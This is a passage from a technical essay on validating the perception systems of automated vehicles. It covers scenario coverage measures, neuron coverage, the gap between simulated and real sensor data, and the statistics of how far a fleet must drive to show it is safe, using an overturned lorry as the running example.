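Combinatorial coverage addresses this. It is the share of all pairs of conditions, or all triples, that occur in at least one test. Software testers use it for programs with many settings, on the assumption that most failures need only a few conditions at once. Consider a small ODD with four conditions, each with three values: light, weather, the obstacle in the lane and its colour. Testing everything takes 3⁴ = 81 tests. There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs. A single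 test contains six of them, so at least nine tests are necessary. Nine are also enough:

| Test | Light | Weather | Obstacle | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Car | Dark |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Upright lorry | Patterned |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Debris | Pale |
| 4 | Dawn | Dry | Upright lorry | Pale |
| 5 | Dawn | Rain | Debris | Dark |
| 6 | Dawn | Fog | Car | Patterned |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Debris | Patterned |
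| 8 | Night | Rain | Car | Pale |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Upright lorry | Dark |

There are 108 triples, and these nine tests contain only 36 of them, so they cover 100% of pairs but 33% of triples. Covering every triple takes 27 tests. Testing only pairs reduces the number of tests much more for a realistic ODD. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, but 20 tests are enough to cover every pair. Some combinations will be impossible on a real road, so engineers have to exclude them and rearrange the tests.

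Test 4, a pale upright lorry at dawn, comes close to the running example. Neither the nine tests nor the full 81 include an overturned lorry, because the list has no such value. If an engineer adds "overturned lorry" as a fourth kind of obstacle, nine new pairs appear, and coverage of pairs drops from 100% to 54 out of 63, or 86%. The omission therefore lowers the score only after somebody adds the lorry to the list. Even then, full coverage of pairs may not expose the failure, because one test can include a pale overturned lorry and another an overturned lorry at dawn, without any test combining all three.

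Some researchers let a neural network find the conditions instead. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe a method called Input Domain Coverage, which compresses each input into a small number of learned features and measures how many combinations of those features the tests contain. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. Developers don't have to draw up a list of conditions, but coverage is measured only against the features the network has learned, and a network that has seen only upright lorries is unlikely to learn a feature for orientation.

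### Coverage inside the network

Other researchers tried to avoid the list by measuring how much of the network the test inputs exercise. The equivalent measure for ordinary software is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* that code coverage is of no use for neural networks, because every input passes through the same arithmetic. In most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up the network.

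They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

NC(T, t) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. Many studies rescale this output to lie between 0 and 1. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage for the same input is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

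Pei and colleagues mention a case much like the overturned lorry, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer after failing to recognise its white side against a bright sky. Their program altered images to both activate unused neurons and make several similar networks disagree. A disagreement indicates that at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the program darkened the image slightly.

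Many variants followed. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others look at groups of neurons. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists criteria introduced as late as 2024. The rationale for these criteria is that neuron states rarely produced by ordinary inputs are more likely to accompany errors on out-of-distribution inputs.

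Evidence against the idea soon followed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the early successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake, rather than from high coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues then built a method that raises neuron coverage while generating adversarial images, and used it to make 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in all. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more errors in only 2 of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

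That study is limited because it counted only adversarial errors, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say explicitly that they do not call neuron coverage useless. For road safety, errors on natural images matter more. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs, even where there was one for adversarial inputs.

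Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion from 2023, replaced the threshold with the spread of the neurons' outputs. Kim and colleagues show why variance fails as a measure of coverage. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though no test was removed. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

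Researchers have since applied the criteria to language models, with similar results. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that inputs which cause errors add only 0.32% more coverage than random noise does. The criteria were better at measuring variety, tracking how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations and how many categories the inputs came from in 30 of 33. Neuron coverage thus remains useful as a rough measure of how varied a test set is, though its inventors hoped for much more.

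A test suite could reach 100% neuron coverage without including an overturned lorry. Even if coverage were below 100%, adding an image of one might not raise it. If the network processes the lorry's pale roof as though it were sky, the image may activate only neurons that earlier images of sky already activated, so the score stays the same even though the network missed the lorry.

### Tools that estimate coverage automatically

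A fleet records far more driving than people can label, so recent tools label it automatically. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) worked with 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from the company Nuro's vehicles. They took 68 types of traffic conflict from an existing catalogue from a large American study of everyday driving, and adapted a vision-language model to decide whether each type occurs in each scene. They then used its answers on 80,000 scenes to develop a much smaller network, also called SCOUT, which uses features the car's perception system has already computed.

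SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average F1 score was 0.80, against 0.84 for the larger model. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the tool reports, and a perfect score is 1. However, a mostly automated annotation program produced the reference labels, which Yildiz and colleagues call human, so the scores measure agreement with that program more than with human judgement.

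A developer can use SCOUT to find out that head-on conflicts, for example, are scarce in the data. SCOUT cannot identify a type of conflict outside its list, because such a scene gets 68 negative answers, just as an uneventful scene does. The experiment also left out the catalogue's group for single-driver crashes, which probably includes a car running into a lorry lying on the road.

In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) turn each moment of driving into a graph whose nodes are lanes, crossings and road users, and search it for nine patterns, such as "ego vehicle enters roundabout". They put scenes that match none of the patterns in a group called "unknown". In nuPlan, a public driving dataset, this group held 1,618 of 72,480 scenes from Boston (about 2%) and 5,457 of 179,144 from Singapore (about 3%). In one of these scenes, the car appears to be in a car park, which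 none of the nine patterns describes.

They also tested whether such a measure predicts performance. For each scene, they computed:

Competence = Coverage × (1 − Complexity)

Coverage is how often the same set of patterns occurs in the training data, capped at 1, and complexity depends on the number and kinds of objects and the movement of other road users. A path-planning network trained on data from Singapore and tested on data from Boston made smaller errors where the competence score was higher, but the correlation was only about −0.1. The score therefore accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in error, which is too little to support a safety claim about any particular scene.

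The overturned lorry lies on a straight road, so the scene would fall under "ego vehicle driving on straight road", the most common pattern in both cities, rather than in the "unknown" group. If the labels recorded the lorry as a generic object, it would raise the complexity a little and so lower the competence score, but a traffic cone would do the same.

### Arguing that the list is complete

A coverage measure cannot show whether the list it relies on is complete, so developers need separate evidence of completeness. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) argue that predefined tags depend on experts and cannot reveal a kind of scenario that the tags don't describe. They use a neural network to sort highD scenarios into categories by similarity, then estimate how much data they would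 need to find a category that is still missing.

The estimate uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon when some are rarer than others. Roßberg and colleagues add an imaginary category with a chosen probability. They simulate drawing scenarios at random until every category, including the imaginary one, has turned up. The number of draws that is enough in 95% of the simulations is the amount of data they require:

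| Assumed frequency of the missing category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenarios | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 scenarios | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 scenarios | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues describe these numbers as approximations, because they ran 100,000 simulations but needed trillions to reach their target precision. Their training set had 9,841 scenarios, enough for only one of the nine cases. Finer categories need more data because some of them are rare, while coarser ones risk grouping dissimilar scenarios together. The researchers have no reliable way to choose between the two. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, so "one in 1,000" refers to their selection of scenarios and not to traffic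 on a real motorway.

The method has a similar weakness to the tags. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that categories produced by clustering represent the scenario space well only if the features are complete. Roßberg and colleagues used the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. These features would represent an overturned lorry only as a stationary vehicle.

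Glasmacher and colleagues use a diagram to break the claim that a scenario list is complete into smaller claims, and test each one by looking for counterevidence. For example, to test whether their basic scenarios cover all constellations of road users, they looked for recorded moments that fitted none. Applying their rules to 13,499 recorded paths through four urban intersections, they identified 59,253 basic scenarios and left no second unassigned. They require each rule to describe what it includes, because a division into "vehicles" and "everything else" would assign every object without showing that the list is complete.

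They also observed saturation, meaning that new types of scenario appeared less often as they added data. Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019), in *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, propose a statistical test of whether a catalogue represents recorded traffic well enough to stand in for it.

In an argument of this kind, one recorded moment that fits no rule refutes the claim that the list is complete, whereas it would hardly change a percentage. A single lorry could therefore refute the claim in principle, but only if the rules distinguish it from other lorries. Glasmacher and colleagues assume a system that responds only to the movements of other road users, and they leave perception out. They explain that a list without colours can be complete for a radar, because a radar cannot detect colour. By the same reasoning, a list for a camera-based detector has to include the colour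 of the lorry and of the sky behind it, as well as everything else to which the network is sensitive, which nobody has fully identified. Glasmacher and colleagues add that a complete list can become incomplete later, for example when a new type of road user appears.

### Coverage as a guide to collecting data

Defenders of coverage measures can reply that an imperfect measure can still be useful. De Gelder and colleagues recommend theirs for deciding whether to collect more data, start a campaign for a neglected part of the ODD, or add categories. In highD, "merging into an occupied lane" had 819 scenarios, while "leading vehicle cruising" had over 100,000, so a developer knows which to look for next. In Braat and colleagues' Boston data, the car was on a roundabout in only 50 scenes. Kim and colleagues similarly value countable targets because they show developers what is left to test and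 when to stop.

This reply is good for data collection, since a developer who fills the gaps in a list will usually have a better library than one who records whatever comes along. But it doesn't support the first premise, because a campaign that follows the list will record more merges and roundabouts, and will capture an overturned lorry only by luck. Aiming for the score can also do harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage produced worse tests.

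The measures are most useful for finding omissions when developers examine the moments that match no category. For example, an engineer who looks at the car park scene in the "unknown" group can add the missing pattern to the list. This works only if the list has no catch-all category. When the list includes "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", highD has no unmatched moments to examine.

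## Whether passing a scenario predicts behaviour in similar ones

A scenario library can cover every category on a complete list and still hold only a few scenarios from each. A safety argument based on the library therefore also requires that the car behave similarly in all scenarios of a category, and that the network respond to simulated or staged scenes as it would to real ones.

### What counts as a pass for perception

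A detector produces an output in every frame, and many wrong outputs do no harm. In the concrete scenario described earlier, a car travelling at 110 km/h is 120 metres from an overturned lorry and has 1.7 seconds, or 17 frames at ten frames a second, to detect it and start braking. The car travels about 3 metres in one frame, so missing the lorry once makes little difference. If the detector misses it for two seconds, the car travels 61 metres and has only 59 left, but needs 65 to stop.

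A pass criterion for perception therefore has to refer to sequences of frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds one from a "hazardous misperception pattern", which combines a driving situation in which some behaviour of the car would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would produce that behaviour. In the paper's example, a car waiting to turn left misses an oncoming vehicle in enough successive frames to start turning. A pattern might be "misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames". Without such a link between perception errors and crashes, a safety case can contain a limit on crashes per million miles and a detector's success rate on single images, but no argument connecting the two.

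They then split the rate of each pattern by the conditions that affect perception, such as rain:

P(pattern) = Σ_o P(o) · P(pattern | o)

Here o is a condition and P(o) is how often it occurs. The formula is always true, but we can estimate P(pattern | o) from tests only if the tested scenes are representative of all scenes with condition o.

The length of each run of missed detections affects collisions more than the overall miss rate does. *Modeling Perception Errors* (2020) simulated cars following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle in more frames prevented more collisions only up to about 75% of frames, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect throughout.

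Long gaps are more likely than they would be if errors were independent, because errors in successive frames are correlated, as with the faded stop sign that a detector misses in every frame. Even partial correlation makes a large difference. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of 17 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁷. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the overall miss rate can still be 10%, but the chance of 17 misses in a row is about 1.9%.

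Engineers can write requirements on sequences of frames in a formal language and let software check them. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes the requirement that a car driving towards the automated vehicle in the current frame must also exist in the previous one. This catches flickering boxes, but a detector that misses a lorry in every frame would still meet this kind of requirement if engineers checked only its output.

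### Testing the detector and testing the car

In a component test, engineers run the detector on a set of frames and compare its boxes with the correct ones. In a whole-vehicle, or closed-loop, test, the driving software controls the car, and its actions change what the sensors record next. This shows whether an error leads to a crash, but a car can also pass for reasons unrelated to its detector. For example, it might stop in front of a lorry because the vehicle ahead stopped.

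Tests at both levels can locate the cause of a failure. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator. On the harder course, a system that located obstacles with a depth sensor failed in 4 of 8 real runs and in none of 8 simulated ones. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all 16 runs, so perception had caused the failures that the simulator did not reproduce.

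Few studies connect differences between simulated and real images to changes in a test's verdict. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real tests in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Of these, 107 compared sensor or perception results and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 reported more than one family of measures, and even those did not necessarily show that a difference in the images had changed the verdict.

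### Why one value can stand for a class in ordinary software

Suppose a program warns the driver at any speed above 80 km/h. A tester can try 60 and 100, then 80 and 81, and be fairly confident about every other speed. This works because a single comparison divides the speeds into two groups and the program runs the same instructions for every speed in a group, which the tester can confirm by reading the code. Software engineers call this method equivalence partitioning, and they call the extra tests at 80 and 81 boundary-value analysis.

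A neural network has no separate instructions for lorries, and training places the boundaries between its outputs wherever that lowers the loss on the training examples. People group images of stationary lorries by meaning, but the network may respond to wheels, contrast or the texture of the road. It could then fail on pale lorries, pale vans and a few dark lorries beside a guardrail, while handling other lorries and vans well. Nobody can tell from the code which images belong to such a group.

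Developers can instead derive groups from the network's errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, record the conditions in which a detector succeeds or fails and use a program to group similar ones. One of their illustrative groups centres on clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. These groups match the detector's behaviour more closely than a list prepared in advance, but the developers still choose which conditions to measure. Salvi and colleagues add a component that monitors for unreliable conditions on the road, partly because even a group that looks reliable can contain unreliable cases.

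### A noise limit for each kind of driving

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested whether one limit on camera noise suits every kind of driving. The study used Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter vision-language-action model that turns camera images into a path of 64 points and a short written explanation. Each of 1,996 recorded clips was altered in eight ways, producing 15,968 altered clips: random pixel noise at four strengths (σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, and fog at two densities.

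The noise limit for each category was the highest σ at which the average path error stayed less than 15% above the error on unaltered clips. The limit for all clips together was 50. The last column gives the share of altered clips with a changed explanation that fell into the two groups where the path moved furthest, out of six groups that a statistical model found.

| Category | Clips | Error, unaltered | Noise limit σ | 95% interval | Largest path changes |
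|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a safety specification needs both a noise limit and a severity figure for each category. Although intersections look more complex than lane keeping, the model tolerated more noise there, perhaps because traffic lights stand out while lane keeping requires precise measurement. But when the model went wrong at a stop signal, the path tended to change more.

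The evidence that noise limits differ between categories is weaker than it appears from the table. Every category's interval includes both 50 and 70. At σ = 70, the average error across the categorised clips was 2.214 metres and the maximum allowed was 2.209, so an error 5 millimetres smaller would have raised the overall limit to 70. The 15% allowance also favours categories in which the model is already inaccurate, since it permits 20 centimetres of extra error for lane keeping and 47 for turning right.

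The variation between individual clips is stronger evidence against treating a category as uniform. The explanation stayed the same under all eight alterations in 26.5% of clips and changed under all eight in 2.5%. Within every category, the path changes fell into at least two severity groups, and category was only weakly associated with severity group (0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer who found that one clip of "following a vehicle" withstood fog and noise would therefore learn little about another clip in that category. The study covers one model and one dataset. It compared planned paths without driving them, so it does not show how many of the changes would have led to a crash.

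### A performance target moved to another condition

Developers often divide a category further by distance and weather. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a lidar detector that meets a performance target in one such condition also meets it in another.

Their detector combined four separately trained networks. It had two measures of uncertainty for each reported car: how much the networks disagreed on the car's position and size, and how low their confidence was. Detections above an uncertainty threshold were discarded before they reached the planner. A stricter threshold removes more false cars but also more real ones. The main target was for at most 1% of the accepted detections to be wrong, averaged over frames.

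Patel and Jung chose thresholds on recordings from one condition and applied them unchanged in another. They tested transfers between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. They repeated each transfer with five random splits of the data, then used a statistical test to classify the target as met, not met or undecided.

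With each frame counted as an independent observation, the test reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases. At the 1% limit, one threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI missed the target in all five divisions. Two transfers between near and far cars missed it in some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain missed it. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds moved to far cars or to rain usually missed the target for at least one of the two uncertainty measures.

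Even the transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and a detector that reported no cars would also meet the limit. Patel and Jung therefore ask for a second target on missed objects, which is the one that matters for the lorry. A common quality score, the AUROC for separating right from wrong detections, also did not reveal the problem in rain. It rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%.

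Frames from one recording share the same cars, road and weather, so they are not independent observations. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, the test decided only 5 of the 240 cases, all of them "met" at the 10% limit. They calculate the minimum number of independent recordings as:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

To limit wrong detections to 1%, a developer needs at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold, accepting a 5% chance of a mistaken conclusion, and at least another 368 to test it, accepting a 2.5% chance. These minimums assume that none of the recordings contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, and KITTI's has 45.

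The frame counts suggest that a target met in one condition can be missed in another, but there are too few recordings to establish this for any of the transfers. A company with a fleet could feasibly record several hundred separate drives in rain, but not several hundred overturned lorries.

### Where the test images come from

Whether a test scene affects the network as a real one would depends on how engineers produce it.

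| Source | What reaches the network | Do the images respond to the car's actions? | Main difficulty with unusual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | Real sensor data from staged objects | Yes | A dummy may not look like the real object |
| Replayed log | Recorded sensor data | No | Someone must already have recorded the object |
| Rendered simulation | Computer graphics and sensor models | Yes | Materials, light and sensor noise are approximate |
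| Neural reconstruction | Views of a 3D scene fitted to a recording | Yes, near the recorded path | Someone must already have recorded the scene |
| Generative simulator | Output of a network trained on recordings | Yes | There may be no real images to check against |

Track tests use the real sensors and vehicle, but engineers can stage only a few objects and have to wait for conditions such as low sun. Replayed logs work well for testing a detector alone. They are less suitable for testing a whole car, because if the software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the next recorded image shows a lorry ahead at the wrong distance.

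Neural reconstruction is meant to combine real appearance with freedom of movement. *Instant NuRec* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a network that turns a short recording from several cameras into a scene made of Gaussian splats, small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The quality depends on staying close to the original route, which is why the simulator AlpaSim keeps the car within 4 metres either side of the recorded path, according to *Argus* (2026). The car can therefore move over by only about one motorway lane to avoid the lorry.

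### Measured differences between simulated and real results

The model-car experiment gives the clearest comparison of verdicts because Lambertenghi and colleagues ran matching tests in several forms. In the mixed-reality tests, the real car drove while software inserted simulated objects into its sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

| System and course | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
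|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator produced false alarms on the harder course with a camera and false confidence in the other two cases. A real car driving on fully simulated images also failed all five runs on the harder course, which suggests that the images caused the false alarms, rather than the simulated motors and steering. On an easier course, every version passed every run. The tests used few runs and a toy-sized car indoors, so they show that verdicts can reverse between simulation and reality, but not how often this happens on roads.

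*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with a full-size car on a 450-metre street in Munich. A camera-based network steered the real car along the street in all three attempts, but in the rendered simulator CARLA it failed all three, after less than a quarter of the route. When Jannussi and colleagues replaced CARLA's images with a reconstruction of the same street, the network completed all three runs. It still drove differently, with 67.3% of its recorded positions outside the reference driving corridor. A test that checked only whether the car reached the end would have missed this difference.

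Reconstructions may also be least reliable at the distances that matter on motorways. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that detectors' outputs on real and reconstructed images agreed less as distance increased. It measured only up to 30–50 metres, depending on the type of object, whereas the car has to detect the lorry from at least 65 metres. Training the detectors further on reconstructed images narrowed the gap. But this changes the network, so the result applies only if the car uses the retrained version.

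A network that gives the same output for a real and a simulated image may have used different parts of the scene. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to an image that would shift a network's output by a set amount, and mapped where those changes fell. They made 2,880 comparisons, using 96 pairs of matching scenes, ten image generators and three networks. In 426 of these (about 15%), the images and outputs matched relatively well but the maps matched poorly.

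That count depends on how Safaei and colleagues ranked the cases, and the agreement was often poor. With the basic generator, the areas that one network marked as drivable in the real and generated images had an average overlap of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. The generator with the highest overlap, 0.58, distorted its images so much that the researchers classed it as a failure. So agreement between outputs does not reliably show whether a simulator is realistic.

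### Can a generator produce what the recordings lack?

Generative driving simulators, also called world models, produce new sensor images in response to the car's movements. Their developers present them as a way to deal with rare events. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that can generate unusual weather and unpredictable pedestrians, and says it can address cases that standard simulators cannot easily recreate.

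*HelloWorld* (2026) makes the more limited claim that a generator can show what the camera in a driving log would have recorded if the car had moved differently or the traffic had been arranged differently. This is useful for new combinations of familiar things, such as a known type of lorry stopped on a bend in fog.

An object missing from the driving logs is harder to test with generated scenes. A generator built on a general video model may have learned from news footage of overturned lorries, so it could well produce one even if no car in the fleet has ever recorded one. Someone would still have to request it or get it by chance, and neither shows how often such lorries occur. The developers would also need real sensor data to check whether the lorry's roof has the right brightness against the sky and returns the right lidar signal. They could test the network directly on any such data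 they had, but without it they can't tell whether the generated lorry is easier to detect than a real one.

Current generators have trouble with more ordinary driving too. *WorldLens* (2025) placed a trained planner inside several of them. The planner did reasonably well when it only had to predict a path from generated images, but completed little of the route when its actions determined the next images. According to *HelloWorld*, a likely contributor is that a generator learns from recorded histories but then has to continue from its own output, where errors can build up. These models are improving quickly, so this gap may shrink, but checking an object that nobody has recorded will still be difficult.

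### Validation, random appearance and tests at the edges

Defenders of simulation expect developers to validate each simulator for a particular use. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) evaluates simulated rain by whether it differs measurably from real conditions and whether the difference changes the test's conclusion. This is a better standard than visual realism, since a simulator can have obvious flaws that don't affect the network.

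*Sim2Val* (2025) describes a simulator test in which engineers took events from real drives, replayed two seconds of each and simulated the next eight. Measures such as the car's distance from the lane centre correlated highly with the real values. The events were junctions, bends and stops, so the result supports using the simulator for those, but doesn't validate it for unfamiliar inputs such as a pale roof at dawn.

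In its evaluation, *SimFusion* (2026), which combines simple and detailed simulators, re-ran all failures from the simple simulators in the detailed ones. This removes false alarms, but developers also need to re-run a sample of the passes, preferably with real sensors, to find false passes.

Another reply is to randomise appearance. The simulator draws thousands of lorries with random colours, textures and lighting, in the hope that a real lorry will be one more variation. If the network detects all of 3,000 independent random lorries, its failure rate on lorries drawn this way is very probably below 0.1%. That is much better evidence than a single pass, and it tests variation within a category. But real lorries do not come from the simulator's random process, and all 3,000 images share any errors the renderer makes.

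Testing at the edges of a category helps when difficulty rises steadily with some quantity. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the path error, averaged over all their clips, rose with the strength of the noise, so a pass at σ = 70 is reasonable evidence about average performance at σ = 40, but weaker evidence about any single clip. The method doesn't work for the pattern on a lorry's roof, because the range of possible patterns has no edge to test.

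### Which conclusions a scenario test supports

A single failure with real sensor data proves that the system has an insufficiency, however well it performs in the category's other scenarios. A failure in simulation could be a false alarm, so it is a good reason to stage the scene on a track. Scenario tests are therefore good for finding faults in a design, and also for comparing versions. If a retrained network fails a scenario that the old one passed under the same conditions, the developers know that retraining made something worse.

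A pass supports only the conclusion that this version of the network handled this sequence of images well enough for the car to stop. Developers can estimate a failure rate from many passes on randomly chosen scenes, but the estimate applies only to scenes chosen in the same way and shown through the same sensors or simulator. To extend it to a whole category of road scenes, they need to know how much the network's performance varies within that category, and have real recordings to check the simulated ones against.

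If testers lay a lorry on its side on a test track and the car stops for it in ten runs at dawn, they have good evidence about how the car responds to that lorry in that light. For the category "overturned lorry", the ten runs are closer to one observation than to ten, because the car faced the same roof each time.

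## How much risk lies in situations never observed

The fourth premise of the scenario-based argument is that the situations missing from the library carry little risk. Developers cannot run the missing scenarios, so the evidence has to come from counting how often a fleet crashes for any reason, or how often it still encounters a new situation.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence, by the same formula that Patel and Jung applied to recordings:

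(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Conversely, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that the car is safe.

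This method needs no list of situations, because a crash into an overturned lorry counts even if nobody had anticipated one. However, the driving distance required makes the method difficult to use.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to American traffic, which then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that automated cars do no worse on injuries.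 Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving before release to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths.

At that time Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were already covering over 4 million miles a week earlier in its growth, so it probably passed RAND's figure within days. However, Waymo accumulated these miles while carrying passengers, not while testing before release.

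Passing 275 million miles doesn't establish how often fatal crashes occur. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Its published percentages imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% upper confidence limit on the fatal crash rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and about 2.9 if all were. Neither figure is directly comparable with RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which counts deaths rather than crashes and covers every kind of American road.

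The rule also assumes that miles are independent and alike. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that edge cases may arrive together because of the date, the weather, a public event or the place. A large fleet can drive 275 million miles in little more than a year, but its record would then include only one or two winters. Waymo's record contains hardly any snow, because the cities in its data don't get much.

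### Counting needless braking instead of crashes

Developers can shorten the distance by counting an event that is more common than a crash. The usual SOTIF example is an emergency brake that activates without reason, as when a car mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The developers start from an acceptable crash rate and work backwards:

acceptable rate of needless braking = acceptable crash rate / (P(vehicle close behind) × P(its driver fails to stop))

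Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptance criterion is one rear-end crash with injuries per 100 million km. When the car brakes needlessly, another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those. The car can then brake needlessly at most once per million km and still meet the criterion. By the rule of three, the validation target is 3 million km without needless braking, instead of 300 million km without a crash.

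The entire reduction in test distance comes from the two probabilities, so they must be right for the moments when the car brakes needlessly. If the car mostly misreads signs above busy motorways, a vehicle will be close behind more often than average, and 3 million km will be too short.

This approach works for detecting needless braking, which can happen on almost any stretch of road. A failure to brake for an overturned lorry can appear only when the car meets one. If a car meets one every 10 million km on average, there is a 74% chance that developers will reach a validation target of 3 million km without finding out whether the car brakes for an overturned lorry.

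### A few common hazards or many rare ones

One imaginary region has ten types of hazard, and a car meets each type once every 10,000 km. Another has 10,000 types, and a car meets each type once every 10 million km. In both regions, a car meets some hazard every 1,000 km on average.

If a car encounters a type of situation at rate λ per km, the chance that the car has not encountered one after d km is e^(−λd). The table shows the average number of types still unseen.

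| Distance driven | Unseen in the region with 10 common types | Unseen in the region with 10,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 3.7 | 9,990 |
| 1 million km | 0 | 9,048 |
| 10 million km | 0 | 3,679 |
| 100 million km | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the developers fix each type of hazard perfectly the first time a car meets it. After a million km, they have solved the problem in the region with common hazards. In the region with rare hazards, they have made about 950 fixes, and the car still meets an unfixed hazard every 1,100 km.

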